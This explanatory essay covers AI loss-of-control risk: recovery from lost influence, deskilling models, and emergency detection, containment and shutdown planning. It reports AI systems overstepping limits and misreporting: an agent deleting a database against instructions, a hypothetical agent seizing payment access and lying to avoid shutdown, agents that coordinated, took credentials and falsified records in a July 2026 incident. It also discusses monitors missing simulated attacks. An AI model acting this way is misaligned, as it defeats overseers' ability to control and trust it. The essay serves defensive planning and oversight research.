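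This rescues the definition, but it makes the date depend on when someone asks. Suppose influence shrinks steadily at 10% a year, and the point of no return comes when influence falls to a tenth of its level at the time of asking. That takes about 22 years, so somebody who asks in 2026 gets 2048. Somebody who asks in 2036, when influence has fallen by more than half, gets 2058. The date has moved by ten years although influence has kept declining at the same rate. This does no harm for one decision made today, but people can't compare dates unless they share a starting point, and a movement that keeps resetting its baseline will always find that it still has time.

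Another participant defended the post as a simplified model, useful because plans go wrong if people assume they will have full influence until the last day. Kokotajlo said he would be happy to call it a simplified model if he revised it. The critic still expected a long series of lost opportunities, with no identifiable point of no return. That goes too far as a general rule, because a developer that publishes a model's weights does so on a specific date and cannot recall them afterward.

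### Political will that comes back

One commenter on Alfour's essay raised a different objection, asking in what sense there is no return if the soft point consists of missing political will, since will can vanish, reappear and vanish again. Alfour had written that it was once conceivable for a single G20 country to make banning superintelligence its priority, or for a Western country to lead a fight against the big technology companies, and that neither was conceivable any longer. The commenter thought both still were. China's leadership might decide that superintelligence must be stopped and force other countries to negotiate. Mass unemployment might bring opponents of AI to power in an election, although the commenter worried that four years between elections could be too long. The commenter conceded that these scenarios were unpleasant and not sure to work.

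Alfour replied that he had written unclearly. He meant to describe a state in which AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern is left, not to claim that governments lack will at the moment.

The reply is coherent, but it makes the soft point very hard to recognise. While it is happening, a three-year period of low political will looks the same as a permanent one, and people who wrongly conclude that it is permanent may stop trying, which would help make it permanent. In the week OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, nobody could have known whether the company would ever retire it.

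There is some evidence that the will to slow AI development does return. OpenAI paused much of its own training twice in 2026, both times after an incident. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic revived the idea of slowing AI development, according to the Internet Governance Project's irritated account, *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Anthropic said that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to decide under competitive pressure. The means to carry out a pause across countries had not returned.

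*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, though its author remains fairly pessimistic. Ord's estimates already include such a change. He puts the risk to humanity's potential this century at about one in three if people mostly keep ignoring it, and halves that because he expects near misses and clearer signs of danger to make them take the risk more seriously. Kokotajlo now works on policy, and in 2026 he and his co-authors published a proposal for delaying superintelligence. Lawfare notes that he has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

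The original argument is still right that people can run out of useful things to do long before the harm arrives, and plans should allow for that. But a single date for the point of no return does not work as a general planning tool. A planner needs separate deadlines for different groups and actions, and an estimate of how likely lost influence is to return.

### What a long project loses by waiting

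The importance of that last estimate is easiest to see with numbers, which here are invented. Suppose a project pays off only if the people behind it have influence on the day they finish. They start with influence and lose it at a rate λ of 0.1 a year, so that it lasts 10 years on average. If it never returns, the probability that they still have it after T years is

P(T) = e^(−λT)

A project that needs 6 years has a 55% chance (e^(−0.6)) of finishing in time, and one that needs 20 years has a 14% chance (e^(−2)). The slower project therefore has to be about four times as valuable to be the better choice. This is the usual argument for working on whatever can be finished soonest.

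Now suppose that lost influence returns at a rate μ of 0.2 a year, so that a loss lasts 5 years on average. At every moment some probability flows out of the state of having influence and some flows back in:

dP/dt = μ(1 − P) − λP

Starting from P = 1, the solution is

P(T) = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × e^(−(λ + μ)T)

The first term is the long-run share of time in which people have influence, which is two-thirds here. The second is the advantage of having influence today, which fades quickly. The probability that people have influence is now 72% after 6 years and 67% after 20, so the slow project needs to be only 8% more valuable than the fast one.

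Neither formula covers the case that seems most realistic, where people's influence comes and goes but may also be lost for good. If permanent loss also occurs at a rate of 0.02 a year, whether or not people have influence at the time, the second formula is multiplied by e^(−0.02T).

| Assumption about influence | 6-year project pays off | 20-year project pays off | Value the slow project needs, relative to the fast one |
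|---|---|---|---|
| Ends for good in exactly 10 years | 100% | 0% | No value is enough |
| Lost at 0.1 a year, never returns | 55% | 14% | 4.1 times |
| Lost at 0.1 a year, returns at 0.2 | 72% | 67% | 1.1 times |
| The same, with permanent loss at 0.02 a year | 64% | 45% | 1.4 times |

The top row replaces the range of possible deadlines with its average, 10 years. Even if influence never returns, this overrates the fast project and gives no chance to a slow one that has a one in seven chance of finishing in time. Real uncertainty about dates may be wider. *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that Ord's 80% range for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) runs from 3 to 100 years. If influence ended for good on that date, which Ord does not claim, the 6-year project would have a 78% chance of finishing in time and the 20-year project a 46% chance.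 These figures assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 10% in each tail.

A single deadline is also misleading when influence returns quickly compared with the length of the project. If influence returned at a rate of only 0.02 a year, or after 50 years on average, the 20-year project would have a 24% chance of succeeding, much closer to the 14% if influence never returned than to the 67% in the table. Alfour's soft point is best read as a claim that the recovery rate will be close to zero, and his critics disagree with him about that rate.

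Which formula applies also depends on the kind of project. The recovery formula counts a project as a success even if its backers lost influence for years along the way. That suits a published safety technique or a draft law, which can sit unused until somebody wants it, but not a government testing institute whose staff leave when a hostile minister cuts its budget. For a project that needs uninterrupted influence, the first formula's 55% and 14% apply, however often influence returns. Planners who expect political will to come and go have a reason to prefer work that stays useful while unused, and to store it where the next people with influence will find it.

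## Models of slow dependence on AI and how hard it is to reverse

The recovery rates used so far are constant, so people who lost control thirty years ago are as likely to regain it this year as people who lost it last month. That is hard to believe when people lose control by gradually coming to depend on AI. The longer they depend on it, the fewer of them remember how to manage without it, and the less reason powerful institutions may have to listen to them.

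*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that slow dependence on AI could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system seeks power or suddenly becomes much more capable. This is one way to reach what Alfour calls the soft point of no return.

### How people could lose influence without an AI revolt

Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason, these systems' need for human work, may matter more. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because businesses need their labour. Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

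Now suppose AI systems can do most of this work better and more cheaply. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Companies and individuals also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, sometimes well before it does. As wages shrink, people lose power as consumers.

A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, productive or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore its population. Even dictators have needed human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that check and make protests easier to prevent, and elections might continue but change little.

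Culture could change in the same way. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out with their communities, but that limit would weaken if AI systems could keep such ideas going without people.

Fixing one of these systems can put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that no longer relies on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend those profits on lobbying for more replacement. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the decline could become effectively irreversible and might end in human extinction, and that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

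### Who would lose influence, and whether they would resist

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about AI-enabled coups, doubts that all humans would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that some people would still own the companies and the computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He can't see why the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, given truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that scenarios in which AI is aligned but all humans lose power are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

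This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but it does little to reassure people who own no capital. Ownership also depends on courts and police, which belong to the state whose loyalties are in question. The difference matters for planning because a small group of human owners could still choose to give power back.

Davidson also thinks society can wait to act, because a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it unfolds, and AI can help to solve it. This assumes that society will still be able to respond later, which Kulveit and colleagues deny.

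In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological criticism that all the feedback in such scenarios pushes in the same direction. In these scenarios, people watch their influence shrink and hardly organise against it. Historically, people have often fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. But he concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, so his examples are better evidence that people resist than that they regain what they lost.

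Jedlička also criticises the assumption that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. AI may affect the European Union differently from the United States or China because the EU has stronger employment protections. If so, some countries could keep skills and institutions that others lose, and recovery might start in the countries that kept them.

None of this shows when a decline becomes irreversible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that finding the tipping points is still a research priority and that, at least for military AI, the idea needs a formal framework that defines it clearly. Two mathematical models from 2026 are meant to locate such a point.

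### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people lose skills when they hand tasks to AI. Human capability, H, runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full skill). Delegation, D, is the share of tasks that people give to AI. Capability changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part of the equation describes learning, which happens only on tasks people still do themselves, hence the factor (1 − D). People learn faster if they already have some skill to build on, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets somebody with no skill start learning again. The second part describes forgetting, which increases with delegation. In the main simulations, the learning rate α is 0.05 and the forgetting rate β is 0.03 per unit of time. The paper does not specify whether a unit is a week, a month or a year.

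Delegation has its own equation, which simplifies to

dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + δD]

Here K is the AI's capability relative to a human expert. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when everyone around them is delegating. The constants γ and δ, both 0.5, set the strength of these two effects.

The equations have two stable outcomes while K is below 1. People either keep all their skills and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill left, depending on where they start. Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people for 200 time steps, with some random variation. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 for K = 0.85, 0.16 for K = 0.90 and 0.05 for K = 0.95. Park and colleagues place the threshold at a K of about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. The name comes from a 1971 finding in ecology that a richer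 food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

Park and colleagues assessed real systems by dividing AI scores by expert human scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later, so by this measure AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. They caution that benchmarks may overstate competence in real work.

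### Regular practice without AI

Their remedy is mandatory practice, such as one working day in five without AI. With K at 0.90, this raises final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but the simulated workers start at about 0.8 and still lose more than 60% of their skill. Capability stays above 0.5, which Park and colleagues treat as resilient, only when people do 40% of tasks without AI. Random AI failures also preserve some capability. If AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, capability ends at 0.35, compared with 0.13 if it never fails.

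The equations imply a minimum amount of practice. If delegation stays fixed at D, and ignoring ε, capability settles at

H = 1 − βD / [α(1 − D)]

This is above zero only if D is less than α/(α + β), or 62.5% with the figures above, so people have to do more than 37.5% of the work themselves. If they did 20% and AI did 80%, their capability would eventually fall below 1%. The simulations give a better result, presumably because they assume that AI can do only 70% of tasks, a limit missing from the published equations. One day in five is not a safe general rule, because the amount needed depends on how fast people learn and forget a particular skill and on how much of the job AI leaves to them anyway.

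### How slow recovery is in the model

Park and colleagues write that recovering from no capability to half would take about 2,000 time units, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Both claims contradict their equations. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which assumes learning stays at its slowest speed, but learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the first equation with no delegation gives about 92 units. The result is 78 if capability starts at 1%, which matches a sensitivity test elsewhere in the paper.

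The table gives the solution for people who start at 80% capability, delegate everything for a while, and then stop using AI altogether.

| Time units of complete delegation | Capability at the end | Time units without AI to return to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 20 |
| 50 | 18% | 57 |
| 100 | 4% | 86 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 115 |

After a short absence, recovery takes twice as long as the loss. Once the absence exceeds about 70 time units, recovery is quicker than the loss, and it never takes more than 119 units. A decade of complete delegation takes about 8 years to undo if a unit is a month, and about 20 years if it is a year.

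Under the model's second equation, people keep delegating as long as the AI is more capable than they are, so the period without AI that recovery requires never begins unless somebody outside the model imposes it. The paper's term "irreversible" is therefore misleading about skill, which in the model always comes back if people practise for long enough. But the term may be right about a society in which nobody has the power or the will to make them practise.

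### Whether the threshold is a finding

The threshold of K = 0.85 depends on where the simulated groups start and is not a special value in the published equations. The groups all start at about 80% capability and 10% delegation, and random variation pushes them into dependence when K is around 0.85. In the equations, keeping all skills and delegating nothing remains a stable outcome until K reaches 1. Below that, better AI steadily shrinks the range of starting points from which people stay independent. With the figures above, the balance point between the two outcomes is 27% of tasks delegated when K is 0.5 and 6% when K is 0.9.

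The data can't settle the matter either. Park and colleagues took forgetting rates from education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation, but they based each rate on a single observed decline, which any falling curve would fit. For aviation, they treated 38% of pilots failing a test as a 38% loss of skill.

Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With internet use as a proxy for delegation, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation using only three parameters. But much of that variation is between countries whose scores were already far apart in 2003, and curriculum changes or the pandemic could explain part of the decline. The test also takes delegation as given and uses only the first equation, so it provides no evidence about the second, which creates the trap. Park and colleagues accept that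 the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

### Policy myopia

The other model concerns institutions. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines governments that use highly capable AI to allocate resources. Policy myopia means dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower and larger dangers. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make this worse. Emergencies use up the money and experts that prevention needs, until officials can no longer judge or challenge the AI's recommendations. By then the systems may also be serving values that people have outgrown.

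The central equation tracks C, an institution's capacity to contest and change AI decisions:

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

D is again the share of decisions delegated to AI, and U is 1 in years when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo argues that once C falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any institution would rationally pay. C reaches the threshold after 15 to 20 years with these rates, after 40 to 50 years with slower ones (0.03 and 0.02), and after 8 to 12 years with faster ones (0.15 for both). Sahoo takes the presence of a threshold in all three cases as a sign that the result is robust.

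It would appear with any rates at all, because C has no way to rise. At best it holds steady, and otherwise it shrinks by some percentage each year and must eventually pass below whatever line one draws. The paper never gives the line a value, though the dates depend heavily on it. With complete delegation and no use of human capacity, the equation gives these results:

| Threshold, as a share of starting capacity | Slow rates | Middle rates | Fast rates |
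|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 45 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| 5% | 58 years | 16 years | 8 years |
| 1% | 90 years | 25 years | 13 years |

No single row reproduces all three of Sahoo's ranges. Adding a small recovery term to the equation can also keep capacity from falling to the threshold. If an institution rebuilds 5% of its missing capacity each year through hiring and training, capacity at the middle rates settles at 23%, above a threshold of 10%. Whether the loss is permanent depends on the size of the recovery term, which the model sets to zero.

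This also weakens the policy comparison. Sahoo reports that formal rights to contest AI decisions would delay the threshold from 18 years to 25, that protected budgets for prevention would delay it to 38, and that a full package of reforms would let capacity recover. But the published equation can't produce a recovery under any policy.

Sahoo offers one piece of evidence about recovery. By his classification, US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not return to its old level when the economy recovered. But a budget is a poor measure of skill, and AI did not cause this decline. The paper also equates these sums with 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year.

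### What doctors lose when they stop using AI

Colonoscopy offers more direct evidence, because doctors do the same task with and without AI and clinics record the results. The AI marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. In a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before their clinics introduced AI. After about three months of routine AI use, the figure for unassisted procedures was 22.4%.

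That is a relative fall of about a fifth, which is worrying in people with so much experience. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews research on AI and doctors' reasoning and rates the result as a signal that needs further testing. The study was the only one of the review's nine main studies to measure unassisted skill after exposure to AI. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

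A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
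| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Among the experienced doctors, the change in the odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have been anywhere from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish result corresponds to a fall of about 27%, just outside that range.

The two studies may be compatible. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, and in an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit of AI came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. Any loss of skill could also be concentrated in these small adenomas. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

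AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that, among six doctors, those who had trained with AI had better results in their later work. In a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than others when they later worked alone. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no decline.

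None of these studies measured recovery. Park and colleagues say that the students who received hints "recovered fully", but those students had no loss to recover from. Budzyń and colleagues found a loss but did not track whether it reversed. Pedersen and colleagues followed doctors after AI was removed, but they averaged the results over the whole last phase, which would hide a brief dip. Measuring recovery would require testing the same people repeatedly after a confirmed loss, ideally after different lengths of time without AI.

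### What a plan should record

Even without a sharp threshold, a recovery rate that falls over time can make some losses permanent. Suppose the rate starts at 0.5 a year when control is lost and then shrinks by about 18% a year (the figures are invented):

μ(a) = 0.5 × e^(−a/5)

where a is the number of years since the loss. If the rate stayed at 0.5, people would always regain control eventually. With the declining rate, they have an 8% chance of never doing so (e^(−2.5)). If nobody notices the loss for three years, and recovery can't begin until somebody does, the chance rises to 25%.

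A plan needs both the date control was lost and the date somebody noticed. Slow dependence may have no clear starting date, but an organisation can record when its staff last did a task successfully without AI, how well they did it, and how many of those people still work there. For example, a hospital's latest evidence that its doctors can work without AI might be from last month or from 2023.

Regular periods without AI would provide these records and give people practice. If performance drops, the organisation should keep testing until it recovers and record how long that takes, because the published studies lack this figure. The plan should also name someone with the authority to withdraw the AI for that long, and set out the staff and money needed to cover the slower work.

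## Emergency plans for detecting lost control and regaining it

After a sudden loss of control over an AI system, people may have only hours to work out what has happened, decide who should act, and stop the system without doing more damage than it would have done. Emergency plans settle as much of this as possible in advance. They usually start with a scale for rating how serious an incident is, since that determines who is notified.

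### Three grades and five warning levels

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built its scale from other people's scenarios. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They placed these 12 on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm).

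| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | An AI coding system deleted a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss | Great harm, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain | In a fictional scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline |
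| Strict loss | The greatest possible harm, with no way back | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues set the line between a deviation and a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in damage. A 2011 US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and they adjusted that threshold for inflation. Eight of their 12 scenarios are bounded losses and four are strict losses. Because none is a deviation, they conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control, though some may be early warnings of it.

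The scale has two axes, but both use the same dollar figure because Stix and colleagues found persistence too hard to cost separately. An event that does little damage at first but that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights, therefore has no natural place on the scale. The $1.4 billion threshold is also high. The same US assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system carried out a cyberattack that caused a $500 million power cut, it would count as a national-level event under the $100 million threshold but only as a deviation under Apollo's.

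In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to spot threats early. They list behaviours that would signal trouble and look for documented cases. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. They also set out five warning levels above a baseline of normal operation.

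| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
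| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most. Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the difference is whether people can still reverse the loss of control. They can at Level 3, but that ability may start to break down at Level 4.

The two scales can disagree widely about a single event. Suppose an AI agent in a company's accounts department gives itself access to a payment system, lies to its supervisor about it and hides the evidence to avoid a shutdown. Staff notice the next morning, stop the agent and find $200,000 missing. On Apollo's scale this is a deviation, because the damage is one seven-thousandth of the threshold and the agent was easy to contain. But the case shows three indicators as well as concealment and measurable harm, which points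 to Level 4 on the other scale. It is unclear from the wording whether Level 4 requires all its conditions or only some of them. If it also requires widespread incidents, the case is Level 3.

The two scales disagree because Apollo's grades mostly reflect damage, while the warning levels also reflect what a system's behaviour suggests about the next incident. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face is hard to grade for the same reason. Agents coordinated, acquired credentials and falsified some records, but people stopped them before they did damage on a national scale. Staff on duty that night would have needed both kinds of information. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that by Level 4 dangerous systems may already be in use at scale, leaving too little time to intervene after detection. Serious preparation therefore has to begin at Level 3 or earlier.

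### Getting a warning to someone who can act

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers did most of the detection themselves, with few outside checks, and their models might behave differently in tests than in real use. The researchers want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also want better standardised tests and more sharing of information, including about who has large amounts of computing power.

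Detection is still weak. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) cites Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 in all ten.

A monitor can also raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves a real loss of control, and a monitor catches half of these but also wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. It would raise about 20 false alarms for each real one, so any given alarm would have about a 5% chance of being real. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates flagged the same run, the chance would rise to 96%. But both monitors would flag only a quarter of real losses, and monitors that use the same records are unlikely to be independent.

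Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write down in advance who takes a warning to whom, and practise the procedure regularly. They say governments should consider requiring companies to report incidents, and should give employees a protected way to raise concerns. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already recommended much of this to the US government, along with a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, inspectors based inside AI companies, and fixed triggers for emergency plans. In one of its scenarios, worried employees at an AI company are well placed to blow the whistle but don't know whom to contact.

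A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off an agreed action. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts is a good example. The rule requires staff to justify carrying on, whereas before July those who saw something odd had to justify stopping. Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants the most serious shutdowns to happen with no human involved, which would save time but remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

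Coordination is harder because the people with the relevant knowledge and those with the power to act may work for different organisations, as was the case with Hugging Face and OpenAI. Somani and colleagues ask developers, government testing institutes and ministries to coordinate more closely, including across borders. China has made some progress, at least in its written plans. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), its emergency planning places AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services in September 2025.

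Rehearsals have become more common since the RAND report. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that OpenAI told Axios its teams work through a range of possible scenarios. A company's private rehearsal can't test whether a rival company or a government ministry would respond when contacted. RAND has also run a crisis exercise that simulated a meeting of senior US security officials.

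### Containing a system and removing the threat

Ross Gruetzemacher's framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* applies once somebody has detected and verified a loss of control. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, and only prevention is useful. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, the right response depends on the cause.

In an adversarial loss, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to whatever people do. An accidental loss comes from the way systems and institutions fit together. For example, many AI agents might interact faster than anyone can oversee, or compete for the same resources until none are left. For accidental losses, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices plunge. If the cut-off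 fails, the system should disconnect. In an adversarial loss, people should escalate their response in steps, each requiring more senior approval than the last, and keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

This division is useful but incomplete. Gruetzemacher also counts gradual dependence on AI as accidental, but circuit breakers suit it badly because there may be no sudden event to trip them. If people have lost the skill to do the work themselves, cutting off the AI could also make matters worse. Responders also have to identify the cause before they can choose a response. In July 2026 the agents coordinated and falsified some records while trying to pass a test, so responders could have argued for either label. Gruetzemacher concedes that the framework does not cover how to tell the two apart during detection.

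Containment means stopping an incident from growing by denying the AI system what it needs to operate, such as computing power or network connections. Containment measures fall into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down groups of data centres or parts of a network. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, possibly including electricity, and would probably harm billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 measures for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future.

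Containment stops the system from acting freely, but it doesn't remove the system or whatever caused the loss of control. Suppose responders cut a data centre's network connection, the attacks stop, and under pressure from customers they reconnect it the next day. If the same software is still there with the same access, the system can attack again. Gruetzemacher describes this as resetting the clock. The situation may even be worse than before, because people have already been through the disruption of one shutdown and the system may have learned from its failed attempt. An adversarial system might also have left dormant copies that start up when people relax the restrictions. OpenAI's repair in early July was a mild case of the same mistake, since the company restarted its tests without knowing about the agents' message board and lost control again within a day.

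Threat neutralisation is a separate step that has to come before anyone lifts containment. After an accident, this may be as simple as disabling the channel agents were using to coordinate. Systems should then restart in a restricted safe mode while staff check them. If an adversary is involved, staff may never be certain they have found everything. They could leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would accept this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

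Recovery has to repair the damage from the response as well as from the incident. Gruetzemacher would judge recovery by how fast services return and by whether people keep the ability to change course later. A government that restored the power grid in a week by giving one company permanent control of it would do well on speed but badly on keeping the ability to change course.

Resilience, the last part of the framework, is work that people do before anything goes wrong. One kind keeps control recoverable, for instance by ensuring that operators can physically shut down power stations in a way that no cyberattack alone can prevent. In the three-state model, this lowers the chance that a recoverable loss becomes permanent. The other kind helps society live through its own emergency measures, with food reserves, medical supplies and backup power. Gruetzemacher adds that both kinds might deter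 an AI system from attempting a takeover by making success less certain. That is speculative, and Gruetzemacher also expects that a system facing replacement might take large risks anyway.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework largely leaves out international coordination. No single country could contain a major incident that had spread across borders without violating other countries' sovereignty.

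### When an alarm justifies a shutdown

Responders will often have to decide while they are still unsure whether the alarm is real. In the simplest version of the decision, they should shut a system down if

p × H × s > C

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, H is the harm that a successful shutdown would avert, s is the chance that the shutdown works, and C is its cost. With a cost of 1, a harm of 50 and a 40% chance of success, the left side is 20p, so responders should act if p is above 5%. (The numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.)

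A 5% threshold means accepting many false alarms. Of 1,000 shutdowns at exactly this probability, 950 respond to false alarms, 30 respond to real ones but fail, and 20 succeed. The harm averted by those 20 equals the cost of all 1,000 shutdowns, but few organisations would keep trusting a procedure that achieved nothing 98% of the time. The formula omits this loss of trust, although every false alarm could make the next shutdown harder to approve.

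Delay raises the evidence needed to justify a shutdown because it makes the shutdown less likely to work. If delay halves the chance of success to 20%, the threshold for acting rises to a 10% chance that the alarm is real. An alarm with a 7% chance of being real would have justified a shutdown at first but no longer does, even though the danger is as likely as before.

Delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to find out more. Suppose the same delay lets staff find out for certain whether the alarm is real. Acting at once has an expected value of 20p − 1. Waiting has an expected value of p × (50 × 0.2 − 1), or 9p, because staff incur the loss from a shutdown only if the alarm is real. Acting at once is better only when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Between 5% and 9%, an immediate shutdown is better than doing nothing, but checking first is better still. The difference in value between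 checking first and shutting down immediately is the option value of waiting, which shrinks when an incident moves fast. If the delay cut the chance of success to 5%, acting at once would be better whenever p was above 5.4%.

Alarms from the monitor described earlier had about a 5% chance of being real, which is almost exactly at the basic threshold. Whether to act on such an alarm depends mainly on how disruptive the response would be. Pausing one training run causes little disruption, so a rule like OpenAI's can require action on an unconfirmed alert.

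Gruetzemacher suggests that the damage needed to justify each class of containment should roughly equal the damage that class would cause. This is a sensible guide to proportion, but responders who wait until an incident has done that much damage will be late whenever it is growing quickly. The formula compares the damage from containment with the harm that people can still prevent, so it can justify a shutdown before anyone has been hurt.

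### Shutdowns that could be disasters themselves

The calculation is very different for a shutdown that reaches beyond one company, because it could interrupt hospitals, payments and food deliveries and might do about as much harm as the incident. As that harm approaches 20, the evidence needed to justify the shutdown approaches certainty, and above 20 no evidence would justify it.

| Situation (harm averted is 50 throughout) | Cost of shutdown | Chance it works | Act if the alarm is more likely real than |
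|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow shutdown, at once | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| Narrow shutdown, after a delay | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Broad shutdown | 10 | 40% | 50% |
| Broad shutdown, after investment in resilience | 5 | 40% | 25% |
| Broad shutdown that probably fails | 10 | 10% | Never justified |

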